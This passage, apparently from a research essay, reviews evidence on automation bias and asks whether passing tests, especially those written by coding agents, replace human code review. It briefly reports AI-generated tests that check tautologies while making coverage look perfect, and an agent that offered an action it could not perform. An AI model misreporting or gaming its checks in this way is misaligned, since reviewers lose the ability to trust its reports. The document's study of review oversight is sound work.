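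Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in 2010 and attributed automation bias largely to attention. When people are busy with several tasks, both experts and beginners look less often at whatever a machine is already watching. But Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) note in *Stuck on Suggestions* that researchers have also observed the bias in people who had only one task, perhaps because the aid's output was hard to verify. A passing check is often hard to verify too, since a reviewer has to read the tests to learn how much a pass shows.

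### Cancers that the software left unmarked

Breast screening offers a closer parallel to a green check. Some clinics use software that marks suspicious areas on a breast X-ray. If it marks nothing, the person reading the X-ray sees no warning, much as a code reviewer sees no failed test.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, gave 20 professional readers 60 cases, half of them cancers, together with the software's output. The readers had to decide whether to recall each woman for further tests. The researchers had deliberately chosen many cancers that the software missed, either because it marked nothing or because it marked the wrong place. The readers did so badly that the researchers showed the same cases to 19 other readers without the software. These are the shares of correct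 decisions:

| Case | Number of cases | With the software | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked in the wrong place | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, unmarked | 9 | 21% | 46% |
| Normal, marked | 12 | 92% | 87% |
| Normal, unmarked | 18 | 94% | 88% |

When the software failed to mark a cancer, readers using it made the right decision less than half as often as readers without it. Some of these cancers were probably invisible on any mammogram. Six experienced readers looked at the images again, knowing where each cancer was, and the researchers excluded six cancers based on their answers. For the remaining unmarked cancers, readers with the software still made the right decision only 33% of the time, compared with 54% for readers without it.

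The researchers planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results, so they couldn't assign readers to the two groups at random. The first row of the table suggests this may matter. Readers with the software also did worse on correctly marked cancers, where the marks should have helped, though the difference could be chance. If it reflects a general difference between the groups, it would account for about 9 of the 25 percentage points on unmarked cancers, leaving 16. Formal qualifications don't explain the gap, since 12 of the 20 readers with the software were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 without it.

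Readers with the software recalled 21% of the unmarked cancers, compared with 46% without it, and 6% of the unmarked normal cases, compared with 12%. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers may have searched unmarked images less thoroughly, or may have noticed something odd and dismissed it because the software had not marked it.

A green check could lead reviewers to search less thoroughly or to explain away their doubts. In the first case, a reviewer might never open the function that computes the delivery fee. In the second, a reviewer might look at "more than 50", wonder whether it should be "50 or more", and decide that the tests would have caught a mistake. Researchers could detect the hasty search by measuring reading time, but to detect the dismissed doubt they would have to ask reviewers to think aloud or to note every line that made them hesitate.

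### Silence can be good evidence

Alberdi and colleagues also point out that the readers' behaviour may have been rational. The software put about two marks on an average case, many of them on harmless spots, so an unmarked case was unusual and informative. All 20 readers had used the software in an earlier trial, with three sets of 60 cases. About a third of those cases were cancers, but each set had only one or two unmarked cancers and 6 to 11 unmarked normal cases. In the new set, 9 of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers.

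The readers had learned under one set of conditions to trust the software when it marked nothing, and the conditions then changed without warning. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful than before. Users can easily fail to notice that an aid has become less reliable. The same could happen on a software project whose tests get weaker because nobody reviews them. The check would still be green, but a level of trust that was once appropriate would be too high for the weaker tests.

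In the earlier trial, with 50 readers, the software did not significantly change the average share of cancers caught or of normal cases correctly cleared. So the experiment with the difficult cases shows what can happen when an aid fails often, but it is poor evidence of how much harm the software did in clinics.

A green check is also a weaker signal than an unmarked mammogram was in that trial. Roughly 7 to 13 of each set of 60 cases were unmarked, whereas 69% of the builds in Rahman and Roy's Travis data passed, and such a common result usually provides little information. The software also examined the whole image for the same signs of cancer the reader was looking for, while a test suite covers only the behaviour its writers thought to test.

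### An explicit all-clear

A green check is an explicit message that the checks succeeded, not just the absence of a warning. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, tested whether explicit all-clear messages make people miss more cancers. They asked 152 volunteers without medical training to search mammograms for a cancer, which was present in 30 of 300 images. About half the volunteers saw a message only when the software flagged a possible cancer. The others saw a message on every image, including "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely" when the software found nothing.

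People who saw a message on every image missed more cancers overall, and their miss rate differed more between cancers the software had flagged and those it hadn't. They had little reason to find the all-clear so reassuring, because it lowered the chance of a cancer only from 10% to about 5% (ten of the 190 images with an all-clear contained one).

The experiment had no group that worked without messages, so it can't show how many cancers people would have found without them. Volunteers who saw "Cancer Likely" on suspect images and nothing on the others also missed more of the flagged cancers than of the unflagged ones. Patterson and Kunar couldn't explain this result, and it may exaggerate the difference between the two ways of showing messages. That difference is still worth testing in code review, where tools routinely display passes as well as failures.

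### Pathologists against the clock

More recent work has studied time pressure, which is familiar to most code reviewers. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts did this first unaided, then at least two weeks later with an AI system's estimate on the screen. Half the images in each round had a ten-second limit per image.

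The researchers counted how often an expert's initial estimate was on the correct side of a medically important 25% threshold but moved to the wrong side after the expert saw a wrong AI estimate. This happened in 38 of 560 aided estimates, or about 7%. Time pressure didn't make it more frequent, with 19 cases in each condition. But the mistaken estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points under time pressure, compared with 19 without it.

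Average accuracy still improved with the AI. The typical error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the clock, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. At the threshold, however, the AI's advice led experts to correct 29 earlier mistakes and make 38 new ones. An aid can therefore improve the average estimate while making the decisions based on it slightly worse.

The 7% figure is a share of all aided estimates, including those for which the AI was right and this error was impossible, so the rate was higher when the AI was wrong. But some experts would have crossed the threshold the second time even without AI, because people's estimates vary, and no group made both rounds of estimates without AI to show how many. In the mammography trial, readers changed about 28% of their decisions between two viewings of the same case.

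Rosbach and colleagues later analysed the same data for anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has seen. A common measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

An expert who first estimates 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has given the AI's advice a weight of 0.5. The pathologists gave the AI almost as much influence as their own first estimates, and somewhat more under time pressure. Experts relied on it less if they were more experienced or had felt more confident when working alone.

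According to research that Rosbach and colleagues cite, a weight near 0.5 is about right for honest, independent advice, and people usually give advice a weight of only about 0.3. A weight near 0.5 is therefore not a bias in itself. Whether the pathologists trusted the AI too much depends on how well they recognised its bad estimates. The review also cites a pooled analysis of medical studies, which found that wrong computer advice raised the risk of a wrong judgement by 26%.

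For code review, the most useful result is that hurried people relied more on the machine. A green check gives a reviewer an easy answer when there is no time to look for a better one, though it doesn't give them a number to move towards.

### What experimenters have shown code reviewers

In the closest software experiments, reviewers saw comments from other people or machines. In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) had 85 developers review a code change and showed some of them an existing comment that pointed out a bug. The researchers recorded whether the developers found another bug of the same type and a bug of a different type. They expected the comment to help developers find the first and distract them from the second.

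Spadini and colleagues found no evidence that the comment made a difference for three of the four bugs. The fourth was a missing check for an absent value, which developers rarely look for in review. Reviewers who had seen a comment about one such bug were much more likely to find another, and no less likely to find the other type of bug. The researchers concluded that comments work as reminders and don't narrow reviewers' attention.

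The experiment was too small to rule out moderate distraction. Even if all 85 developers had contributed to every comparison, each group would have had about 42 people, enough to reliably detect only a very large difference, such as 50% of one group finding a bug and 20% of the other. The finding also may not apply to test results, because a green mark, unlike a comment, doesn't alert the reviewer to a particular kind of mistake.

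Machine-written reviews more clearly influenced where people looked. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed programs with or without a review already written by a language model, and the researchers recorded more than 50 hours of their activity. Those who started from the model's review concentrated on the places it had flagged and searched less elsewhere. They found more minor problems than people working alone, but not a greater number of serious ones. According to the summary in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), they also didn't save time or feel more confident.

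*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) takes this as a sign that automated support can draw attention to the easier problems, and lists automation bias among the open challenges for code review. The experiment supports the claim about attention. It is weaker evidence of harm, because failing to find additional serious defects doesn't necessarily mean finding fewer. A clear case of automation bias would require evidence that people missed serious defects in unflagged code that they would have found on their own.

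The quality of the machine's review also matters. Yang and colleagues tested current review agents on 1,000 changes from open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. The best agent included the bug among its first five comments 71.9% of the time, up from 47.7% for the best model five months earlier, though agents did much worse on private company code. Concentrating on what such an agent flags is more reasonable than it was in 2024. But as the agent improves, reviewers also become more inclined to trust code it doesn't flag, and they get less practice at finding what it misses.

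Developers' preferences can't establish whether an aid makes them careless. At WirelessCar, a Swedish company, researchers tried one tool that showed a machine-written review at the start and another that answered questions on request. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports that developers generally preferred to start with the machine's review, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Starting with that review is more likely to direct their attention before they have formed their own view. CI status comes at a similar point, since the developers in Heander and colleagues' study considered it before they read any code.

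These experiments show that information beside the code can change where reviewers look and what they find. None of them varied whether a reviewer saw a passing test result, so they don't show whether a green check, which points to no particular line, has any such effect.

### Badges on project pages

Many open-source projects display badges, small images with a message such as "build passing" or "coverage 92%", on their front page. Trockman and colleagues studied them in 2018 on npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages. They found that badges showing build status, test coverage or up-to-date dependencies were mostly reliable signals, since projects that displayed them tended to have more tests and fresher dependencies.

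This evidence is about projects, but a reviewer has to judge a single change. A build badge normally shows the result of the latest run on a project's main branch, and the people who read it are usually deciding whether to use the package. Maintainers who display a badge may also be more diligent, in which case the badge would correlate with quality without affecting how anyone reads code. If the online shop had a badge, it would have been green both before and after the faulty delivery rule was added.

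A reliable badge could be consistent with either kind of review. A project with many tests gives its reviewers better reason to trust a pass, but also more opportunity to trust one too much. Comparing projects with and without badges can't show which happens, because it doesn't measure how closely reviewers read the changes.

### Short of time, or short of responsibility

Reviewers may read passing changes carelessly for reasons largely unrelated to trust in the tests. The simplest is lack of time, since someone with ten changes to review in an hour has six minutes for each, whether or not the checks pass. Tiredness has a similar effect. *Towards debiasing code review support* (2024) notes that reviewers worn down by many decisions tend to write incomplete comments. If time were the only cause, hiding the check results wouldn't make anyone read more carefully. The pathology results suggest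 that trust and lack of time can also combine, since people under pressure relied more on the machine.

A sense of shared responsibility may also explain automation bias. People often make less effort in a group than alone, which psychologists call social loafing, and Aviation Today reports Skitka's suggestion that they treat a computer as another member of the team. Consistent with this, students in the flight data who felt that the aid had taken over some of their responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). However, they answered the questions afterwards, so some may have blamed the aid for mistakes they had already noticed.

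In another experiment that Skitka describes, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, and the pairs missed about as many unannounced events as the individuals did. The second student in each pair also had multiplication problems to solve, so their attention was divided, like that of a colleague reviewing code between meetings. Two reviewers who both see a green mark may each assume that the tests or the other reviewer has dealt with the details.

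An experiment that hides test results from reviewers could miss a loss of care that comes from having automated tests at all. If the company still blocks every failing change from being merged, reviewers know that the tests are there to catch mistakes, so they may be equally relaxed whether or not they see a green check. The experiment would then correctly show that displaying the check does no harm. To detect the effect of having tests at all, researchers would need some reviewers who believe that no tests will run.

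### Defects become rare

People also miss a higher share of targets when targets are rare. Patterson and Kunar describe a large body of research on this effect and cite an estimate that initial breast screening misses 20% to 40% of cancers. People stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing, and they want stronger evidence before they report a find.

Tests make coding slips rare in the changes that reviewers read. In the invented project of 1,000 changes, a reviewer who only looks at changes after they pass will encounter a slip about once in 90 reviews instead of once in ten. After a few months, the reviewer may search less thoroughly without thinking about the tests. Some of this is sensible because there are fewer slips to find. But the reviewer could easily become less thorough about misread requirements too, which remain about as common as before.

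If reviewers miss defects because defects are rare, hiding the green mark wouldn't help, because they would still be reading mostly clean code. Researchers could separate the effect of rarity from the effect of the mark by varying both. One group of developers might review 50 changes, five of them with a planted defect, while another group reviews 50 changes with planted defects in 25. A random half of the changes in each group would carry green marks. The first group should miss a larger share of the defects, with or without a mark, if rarity is the cause, and both groups should miss more defects under a green mark if trust in the check is the cause. The sessions would have to be short, since developers who keep finding defects under green marks will soon stop trusting them.

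## Do an agent's test results replace the reviewer's own judgement?

A coding agent can write a change, write tests for it, run them and open a pull request reporting that they passed. The reviewer then gets the code and the evidence that it works from the same source. In the most comprehensive survey so far, most reviewers say that passing tests alone wouldn't lead them to approve an agent's change. Review records show that many agent-written changes get little visible human review, but not that passing tests are the reason.

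### One misunderstanding can shape the code, the tests and the report

Suppose the online shop has an agent implement its delivery rule. The issue specifies free delivery on orders of 50 euros or more, but the agent misreads this as more than 50. It writes the function that way and adds six tests, one of which checks for a 5-euro fee on an order of exactly 50 euros. All six pass, and the agent states in the pull request that the tests cover the boundary.

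When the developer made this mistake, the missing test for exactly 50 revealed it. The agent's version includes that test, but it checks for the wrong fee, so the reviewer has to compare the test with the issue to notice the mistake.

A passing CI check adds little here. The server reruns the agent's six tests, so the reviewer knows that the agent's report is true. But the agent based both the tests and the code on the same reading of the rule, so the tests can pass even if that reading is wrong.

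Losing that independence can make passing tests much less informative. Suppose an agent misreads the requirement in 100 of 1,000 changes, and a colleague who writes the tests from the original issues independently misreads one issue in ten. At most 10 of the 100 faulty changes then pass, because both would have to make the same mistake. Of the 900 sound changes, 810 pass. The chance that a passing change rests on a misreading is therefore at most 10 in 820, or 1.2%. If the agent writes both the code and the tests from a single reading, all 1,000 changes pass and the chance is still 10%, the same as before testing.

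The colleague's tests also fail on 90 sound changes, and somebody has to sort out those failures. But each one shows that two readers understood an issue differently, which a team may want to know.

If sound and faulty changes both arrive with passing tests, the test results can't help a reviewer tell them apart. This problem also arises when developers test their own code, but agents can make it more common because an agent can keep editing until its tests pass and only then open the pull request.

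Other people wrote the project's older tests, usually for other reasons, so passing them is still independent evidence that the agent hasn't broken existing behaviour. This holds only if the agent left them alone, so a reviewer should check whether the change edits or deletes any. A single green mark covers both old and new tests and doesn't show which ones the agent wrote.

### What reviewers say they accept as evidence

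Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries about human-written and AI-written pull requests. They recruited through LinkedIn and by emailing developers from open-source projects, including some known to receive agents' changes. Of the respondents, 78.2% had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Each respondent answered matching questions about human and AI authors, so differences in how cautious respondents were can't explain the results.

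The table gives their answers to two questions: what most often convinces them that they have verified a change enough to approve it, and what they typically do when part of a change is probably fine but they can't verify it in time.

| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Enough to approve: tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Enough to approve: I can reason through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
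| Enough to approve: the responsible person's explanation | 15.9% | 8.8% |
| If unsure: approve and document the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| If unsure: ask for specific evidence | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| If unsure: block approval until someone resolves it | 19.4% | 43.9% |

Half of the respondents gave the same approval criterion for human-written and AI-written code. Among those whose criteria differed, 44 relied on tests for human-written code but on their own reasoning for AI-written code, while only six did the reverse.

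When asked how they verify non-trivial logic, 65.0% of respondents said they run or inspect the tests for AI-written changes, compared with 52.1% for human-written ones. So they report checking the tests more often for AI-written changes, but accepting them less often as grounds for approval. If these answers describe what people do, they are evidence against crowding out, where automated evidence leads reviewers to do less checking of their own.

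Only 15.0% said they verify non-trivial AI-written logic by trusting the output if the tests pass. For human-written code, 52.6% said they trust the author's reasoning, but that answer didn't mention tests, so the gap doesn't show how much less reviewers rely on passing tests when an agent wrote the code.

Respondents also ranked eight review activities by the time they take. For AI-written changes, running the code locally moved up from an average rank of 5.98 to 4.91, while working out the intent from the pull request's description moved down from 2.98 to 4.01. Spending less time on the description makes sense if the agent wrote it, since it may repeat the agent's misreading. But the reviewer must then find the intent elsewhere, and respondents were not significantly more likely to say they check AI-written changes against the requirements. Running the shop's code locally exposes the mistake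 only if the reviewer tries an order of exactly 50 euros and knows what the fee should be.

Of the 158 respondents who described AI-written changes as harder to approve, 64 mentioned missing project context and 25 mentioned weak or misleading evidence, including tests. The two problems are related, because an agent won't write a test for an unwritten rule it has no information about. Rahman and colleagues caution that their survey doesn't establish that AI-generated tests are less reliable in general.

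Respondents were describing their own habits, and the survey's design may have exaggerated the contrast between how they review human-written and AI-written changes. The question about human-written changes always came first, with the AI version on the same page, so respondents could see that the researchers were looking for a difference. The survey also didn't ask how they would review the same agent-written change without test results, which is the comparison that would show whether those results replace the reviewer's own judgement.

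### What a pass is worth for different changes

A second paper from the same survey comes closer by holding the check result fixed. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) report how likely respondents were to accept eight types of change without asking for more explanation, assuming that CI had passed. These are the shares who answered "likely" or "very likely" for five of the types:

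| Change that has passed CI | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| New tests for existing behaviour | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Restructuring that should not alter behaviour | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance improvement | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

Whether reviewers would rely on passing tests depends far more on the type of change than on who wrote it. Hardly any reviewers would accept security-sensitive code just because it passed its tests, whoever wrote it, but most would accept an agent's cleanup on that basis. This is sensible, since a mistake in cleanup usually does less harm and tests rarely show whether code is secure.

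The pattern makes less sense for restructuring and new tests, where the drop in acceptance for AI authorship was largest. Restructured code should behave exactly as before, and a project's older tests, which the agent didn't write, check for that. Respondents may have been thinking of sprawling changes, or of agents that edit the old tests.

By contrast, 61.5% would probably accept an agent's new tests for existing behaviour. A pass is especially weak evidence for such a change because it shows only that the tests agree with the current code. A test that checks nothing would also pass, as would one that records an existing bug as correct. Some reviewers are alert to this. One respondent had "stopped glancing over boilerplate and test additions" because AI-generated tests often make coverage look perfect while testing tautologies. For example, a tautological test might call the fee function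 twice and check that the answers match.

Two thirds of respondents (66.5%) want CI or the tests to pass before they start reviewing an AI-written change, and 51.0% are more likely to postpone or skip a change that alters behaviour without adding tests. A pass is then a condition for starting human review, not a substitute for it. However, an agent can add tests and get them to pass without anyone's help, so these conditions do little to separate its good changes from its bad ones.

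The AI version of the question asked about additional human explanation and again always came second. Rahman and colleagues therefore treat the differences between authors as upper limits on the effect of authorship.

### Experiments that changed only the label

If reviewers distrust agents as much as they say, telling them that an agent wrote the code should make them more careful. Three experiments have tested the effect of such information, with mixed results.

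*Plausible Is Not Enough* summarises an experiment by Huang and colleagues in which 37 students reviewed pull requests that carried a man's, a woman's or a machine's name while the researchers tracked their eyes and scanned their brains. Students accepted requests with the machine label slightly less often. The label referred to an automated repair tool that predated today's language models.

In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024), Tang and colleagues had 28 students validate and repair code from a language model and told only some of them where it came from. Those who knew did better and used search and navigation features more, 4.6 times on average compared with 2.8. The difference in feature use could easily be due to chance (p = 0.078), and the students were fixing code, not deciding whether to approve it.

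In the largest experiment, as Rahman and colleagues summarise it, Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed revision labelled as either human or AI. The label made no statistically supported difference to their decisions, but more complex code led them to accept more incorrect revisions.

Singh's experiment is the most relevant of the three, because developers made an accept-or-reject decision and the sample was reasonably large. It suggests that labelling a change "AI" doesn't automatically produce the caution people report. But a label alone provides less context than the survey, where respondents could also think about who had prompted the agent and who would maintain the code. None of the three experiments, as reported, varied whether a passing test result came with the change.

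### How much human review do agents' changes get?

Public repositories show only the reviews that were recorded. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review, 22.7% had reviews only by AI agents, and people visibly took part in the remaining 15.9%.

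Most of these changes were merged anyway. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) reports that 71.5% of what appears to be the same set of requests were merged. Even if every request that a person reviewed was merged, at least 55.6% of all the requests, or over three quarters of the merged ones, must have been merged without a recorded human review.

The low overall rate of visible human participation in agent-written requests mostly reflects which projects use agents, rather than how reviewers treat agents' work. When Duma and colleagues compared agents with human authors in the same projects, people visibly took part in 30.1% of agent-written requests and 30.8% of human-written ones. The researchers also counted requests with no comments as unreviewed, so their figures leave out silent approvals.

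Reviewers took part about as often on agent-written requests as on human-written ones, but they wrote less. In the shared projects, 25.9% of human comments on agent-written requests were instructions to an agent, such as a command to fix a formatting error, compared with 1.6% on human-written requests. Without those instructions and commands to other automated tools, there were 0.43 comments per agent-written request (4,164 comments on 9,616 requests), compared with 0.74 per human-written request. Counting instructions to agents as review raises the figures to 0.60 and 0.75. The comparison doesn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

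*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) uses a better measure for this purpose, because it counts formal reviews, which on GitHub include approvals without comment. It covers open-source projects from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate for AI-assisted requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a small number of very active people probably caused it.

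Among people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, to below 30%. This group already had less review than others, and working with agents appears to have widened the difference.

### Longer conversations, faster decisions

When a person does comment on an agent's code, the conversation tends to run slightly longer. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) collected 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects and found 11.8% more rounds when people reviewed agent-written code than human-written code. The extra rounds may not mean closer scrutiny.

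The increase is small, though, at about a fifth of a comment over the average of 1.76 for conversations about human-written code, and the count includes the agent's own replies. In one 16-turn exchange, the agent offered to open a separate pull request, and the reviewer learned only later that it couldn't. Only 6,519 of the conversations involved people reviewing an agent's code. The study also covers only conversations that took place, so it doesn't measure how many changes nobody discussed.

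Questions and other attempts to understand a change made up 31% of reviewers' opening comments on human-written code but 17% on agent-written code. Reviewers might have expected poor answers from an agent, or already known the intent because they had assigned the task. Still, asking why an order of exactly 50 euros is charged for delivery is one of the simplest ways to expose a misread requirement.

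*When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* reports a median time to decision of less than an hour for pull requests from OpenAI's Codex, compared with 13 hours for those from GitHub's Copilot. 82.6% of the Codex requests were merged, and 43.0% of the Copilot ones. A developer may have read the code in the agent's own interface before opening the request, so a short wait on GitHub doesn't prove a hasty review.

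In many cases the reviewer is probably the person who gave the agent its task. Cynthia and colleagues found that core developers more consistently required passing checks, but that analysis covered only requests that the same developer had assigned to an agent and then merged. Such a developer is well placed to notice that the agent misunderstood, because they know what they meant. But if their instruction was ambiguous, no other person has checked it.

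Failed checks count against agents' changes. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that each additional failed check was associated with about 15% lower odds of merging. At that rate, a pull request's 70% chance of being merged would drop to about 66% with one failure and 59% with three. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) found test failures in 18.1% of bug fixes that were closed without merging, and incorrect or incomplete fixes in 15.3%, so a person or a tool was evidently judging whether the fixes worked.

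None of this shows how closely people read the changes that passed. Duma et al. and Zhong et al. compare agents with human authors but don't separate passing requests from failing ones, so their results are about authorship and provide little evidence about either the adoption effect or the result effect.

### Twice the output and the same reviewers

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed record of code review under heavy AI use. The study followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief asked staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. Ten months later, that number had roughly doubled, and the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

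The number of requests more than tripled, while the number of human reviewers grew by half. The share of requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a human-written comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share that received an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

The number of requests that received a human comment rose by roughly two thirds, but the total number of requests about tripled, so the percentage with a comment fell. The typical reviewer commented on about three requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. It looks as if reviewers still cared but had a fairly fixed capacity for detailed work, and approved most of the extra changes without comment.

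Reviewers did not neglect AI-written changes either. After the target took effect, requests marked as AI-written received about 9% more human comments than others and took about 20% longer from first review to merge, allowing for author, month and size. They were no less likely to have a human reviewer. The company decided which requests to mark as AI-written, so the marked ones may have differed in other ways.

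Thinner review didn't lead to an obvious rise in faulty changes. The share of requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly across the company. Reversals per developer rose to about 1.4 times the earlier level, but total output rose more. Within two weeks of merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same project.

This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weaker evidence that reviewers missed nothing important, because He and colleagues had no data on customer incidents or on how hard the code was to maintain. Both of the study's measures could easily miss the shop's mistake. A customer might complain after a month, and another developer might then correct one character without reversing anything.

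Evidence from many companies shows reviewers objecting more often when firms use coding agents. *SonarQube Cuts PR Review Load Slowed by AI Agents* (Cross, 2026) summarises a Harvard working paper that covers more than 725,000 workers at over 700 companies. At firms using coding agents, the time from opening a request to merging it rose by 49%, and formal requests for changes nearly doubled from a baseline of 13%. Jellyfish, the software company that supplied the data, credits what appears to be an earlier version to Fiona Chen and James Stratton, and says of that version that code quality didn't seem to be suffering.

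Requests for changes increased, whereas they should have fallen if reviewers were simply accepting passing tests. People, or the tools working for them, were therefore still finding things to object to. This doesn't show that scrutiny rose, because reviewers who read less closely can still object more often if the code contains more faults. The longer time to merge doesn't show it either, because much of that time may have been spent waiting.

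### Reading for intent, or checking that it runs

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey in which LeadDev, a publication for engineering leaders, asked 377 engineers and leaders in the United States and Europe directly about the depth of review. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and has an interest in showing that human reviewers are overloaded.

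Of those surveyed, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But 58% said they understand the intent of the code without understanding every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Of the respondents in all these surveys, that 11% came closest to saying directly that test results have replaced their judgement, but their answers don't show whether they read code more carefully before it came with tests.

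Knowing the intent of the code but not every detail may be reasonable when the risk is low, and the intent is the right place to start when looking for a misread requirement. It wouldn't be enough in the shop's case, where the intent of the agent's code sounds right but a single comparison is wrong.

In the same survey, 47% said their organisations rely on agents to review code that those agents wrote. The independence problem can then affect the review too. An agent that read "50 euros or more" as "more than 50" when writing the code may do so again when reviewing it. The human reviewer would then see a passing test and a favourable review, both based on the same mistake.

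### What close reading finds after the tests have passed

When maintainers are asked to judge agents' changes, they object to many that have passed the tests. The clearest case is METR's blind review, in which maintainers would have rejected an estimated half of the passing changes. According to The Decoder, the changes were for three established Python projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. LeadDev puts the rejection rate at between half and two thirds, depending on the model.

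The tests in that study came from the projects rather than the agents, and the maintainers still found plenty to reject. Independent tests therefore solve only part of the problem, and passing tests that the agent wrote itself should count for less.

The study also shows that experienced maintainers still use their own judgement on code that passes its tests when they have the time and a reason to. It can't show what they would do with twenty requests waiting. METR interprets the result as a warning about benchmark scores, not as a fixed limit on what agents can do.

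### How caution and thin review can coexist

Reviewers can give agents' changes extra care and still give each change less time than before. Suppose a reviewer has 300 minutes a month and used to review 20 changes, spending 15 minutes on each. She now receives 40, of which agents wrote 36, and spends 20% longer on an agent's change than on a colleague's. She therefore has about 6.4 minutes for a colleague's change and 7.6 for an agent's. She is stricter with agents, but every change gets about half the time it used to. The company that He and colleagues studied showed a similar pattern: reviewers left slightly more comments on AI-written changes and fewer on changes overall.

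Survey answers and repository counts also cover different changes. People who say they reason through critical cases are probably thinking of changes that have them. Repository counts include every typo fix and library update, and most of Rahman and colleagues' respondents would accept an agent's low-risk cleanup once the tests pass. A project could leave many pull requests unreviewed and still review the important ones carefully.

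Careful reasoning also leaves no trace in the repository when the reviewer approves without commenting, as happened in some of the think-aloud reviews. The repository figures are therefore less alarming than they first appear, but nobody can use them to confirm what reviewers say about themselves.

Larger changes may weaken scrutiny regardless of test results. At He and colleagues' company, AI-written requests had a median of 66 changed lines, compared with 41 for others. In Singh's experiment, developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. A reviewer might intend to reason through the critical cases but find that there are too many.

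People may describe their habits too favourably, which would explain some of the mismatch. People who volunteer for a survey about reviewing AI-written code may also be more careful than average. These explanations can all be true, and the available figures don't show how much each contributes.

Passing tests could still play a part, especially if hurried reviewers rely on them more, as hurried pathologists did on their AI system. But at He and colleagues' company, automated AI reviews spread just as human review declined, so people may have been relying on those reviews or running out of time.

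### No study has isolated the effect of the attached results

None of these studies compares reviews of the same agent-written change with and without its test results. The surveys ask about different authors, the label experiments change the author's name, and the repository and company studies record what happened while authorship, workload and tools were all changing. Rahman and colleagues call for controlled experiments on the evidence that comes with a change. These would measure how many defects reviewers find, how long they take and how much they rely on generated tests.

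Such an experiment would need to separate the tests from their result. Developers could review the shop's faulty change in one of three forms, assigned at random:

- The code alone.
- The code with the agent's six tests, and a note that nobody has run them.
- The code with the same tests, and a report that all six passed.

The tests might help reviewers even though one of them is wrong. The agent's misreading is easier to see in a test that requires a 5-euro fee on a 50-euro order than in a comparison sign in the function. If reviewers find the fault more often with the unrun tests than with the code alone, reading the tests helps. If they find it less often once they see the report, the passing result is replacing some of their own judgement. The two effects could cancel out, so an experiment that compared only the code alone with the code, tests and report together might detect neither.

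The note that nobody has run the tests is necessary because reviewers know that agents usually submit work that passes. If the researchers only hid the result, most reviewers would probably assume a pass, and the experiment would compare a visible pass with an assumed one.

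## What keeps a passing check from replacing review?

A team can guard against misplaced trust in passing checks without knowing how common it is. Some remedies make a passing check more informative, and others change how reviewers approach it. Few have been tested in experiments.

### Reading the tests first

The easiest remedy is to open the test files before the production code. A reviewer of the online shop's first version would see tests for orders of 60 and 40 euros, and could ask about an order of 50 before reading the function that handles it incorrectly.

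Spadini, Palomba and colleagues studied the effect of reading tests before production code in *Test-Driven Code Review*, a 2019 experiment in which 93 developers carried out more than 150 reviews. Developers who read the tests first found a larger share of the defects in test code and the same share of those in production code. They also reported fewer maintainability problems in the production code, so reading the tests first seems to have shifted their attention more than increased it.

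That tradeoff may suit a team that relies heavily on its checks, but it is worse for a team whose main problem is confusing code. The experiment also didn't vary whether developers saw a passing result, so it doesn't show that reading tests first makes developers trust a passing check less.

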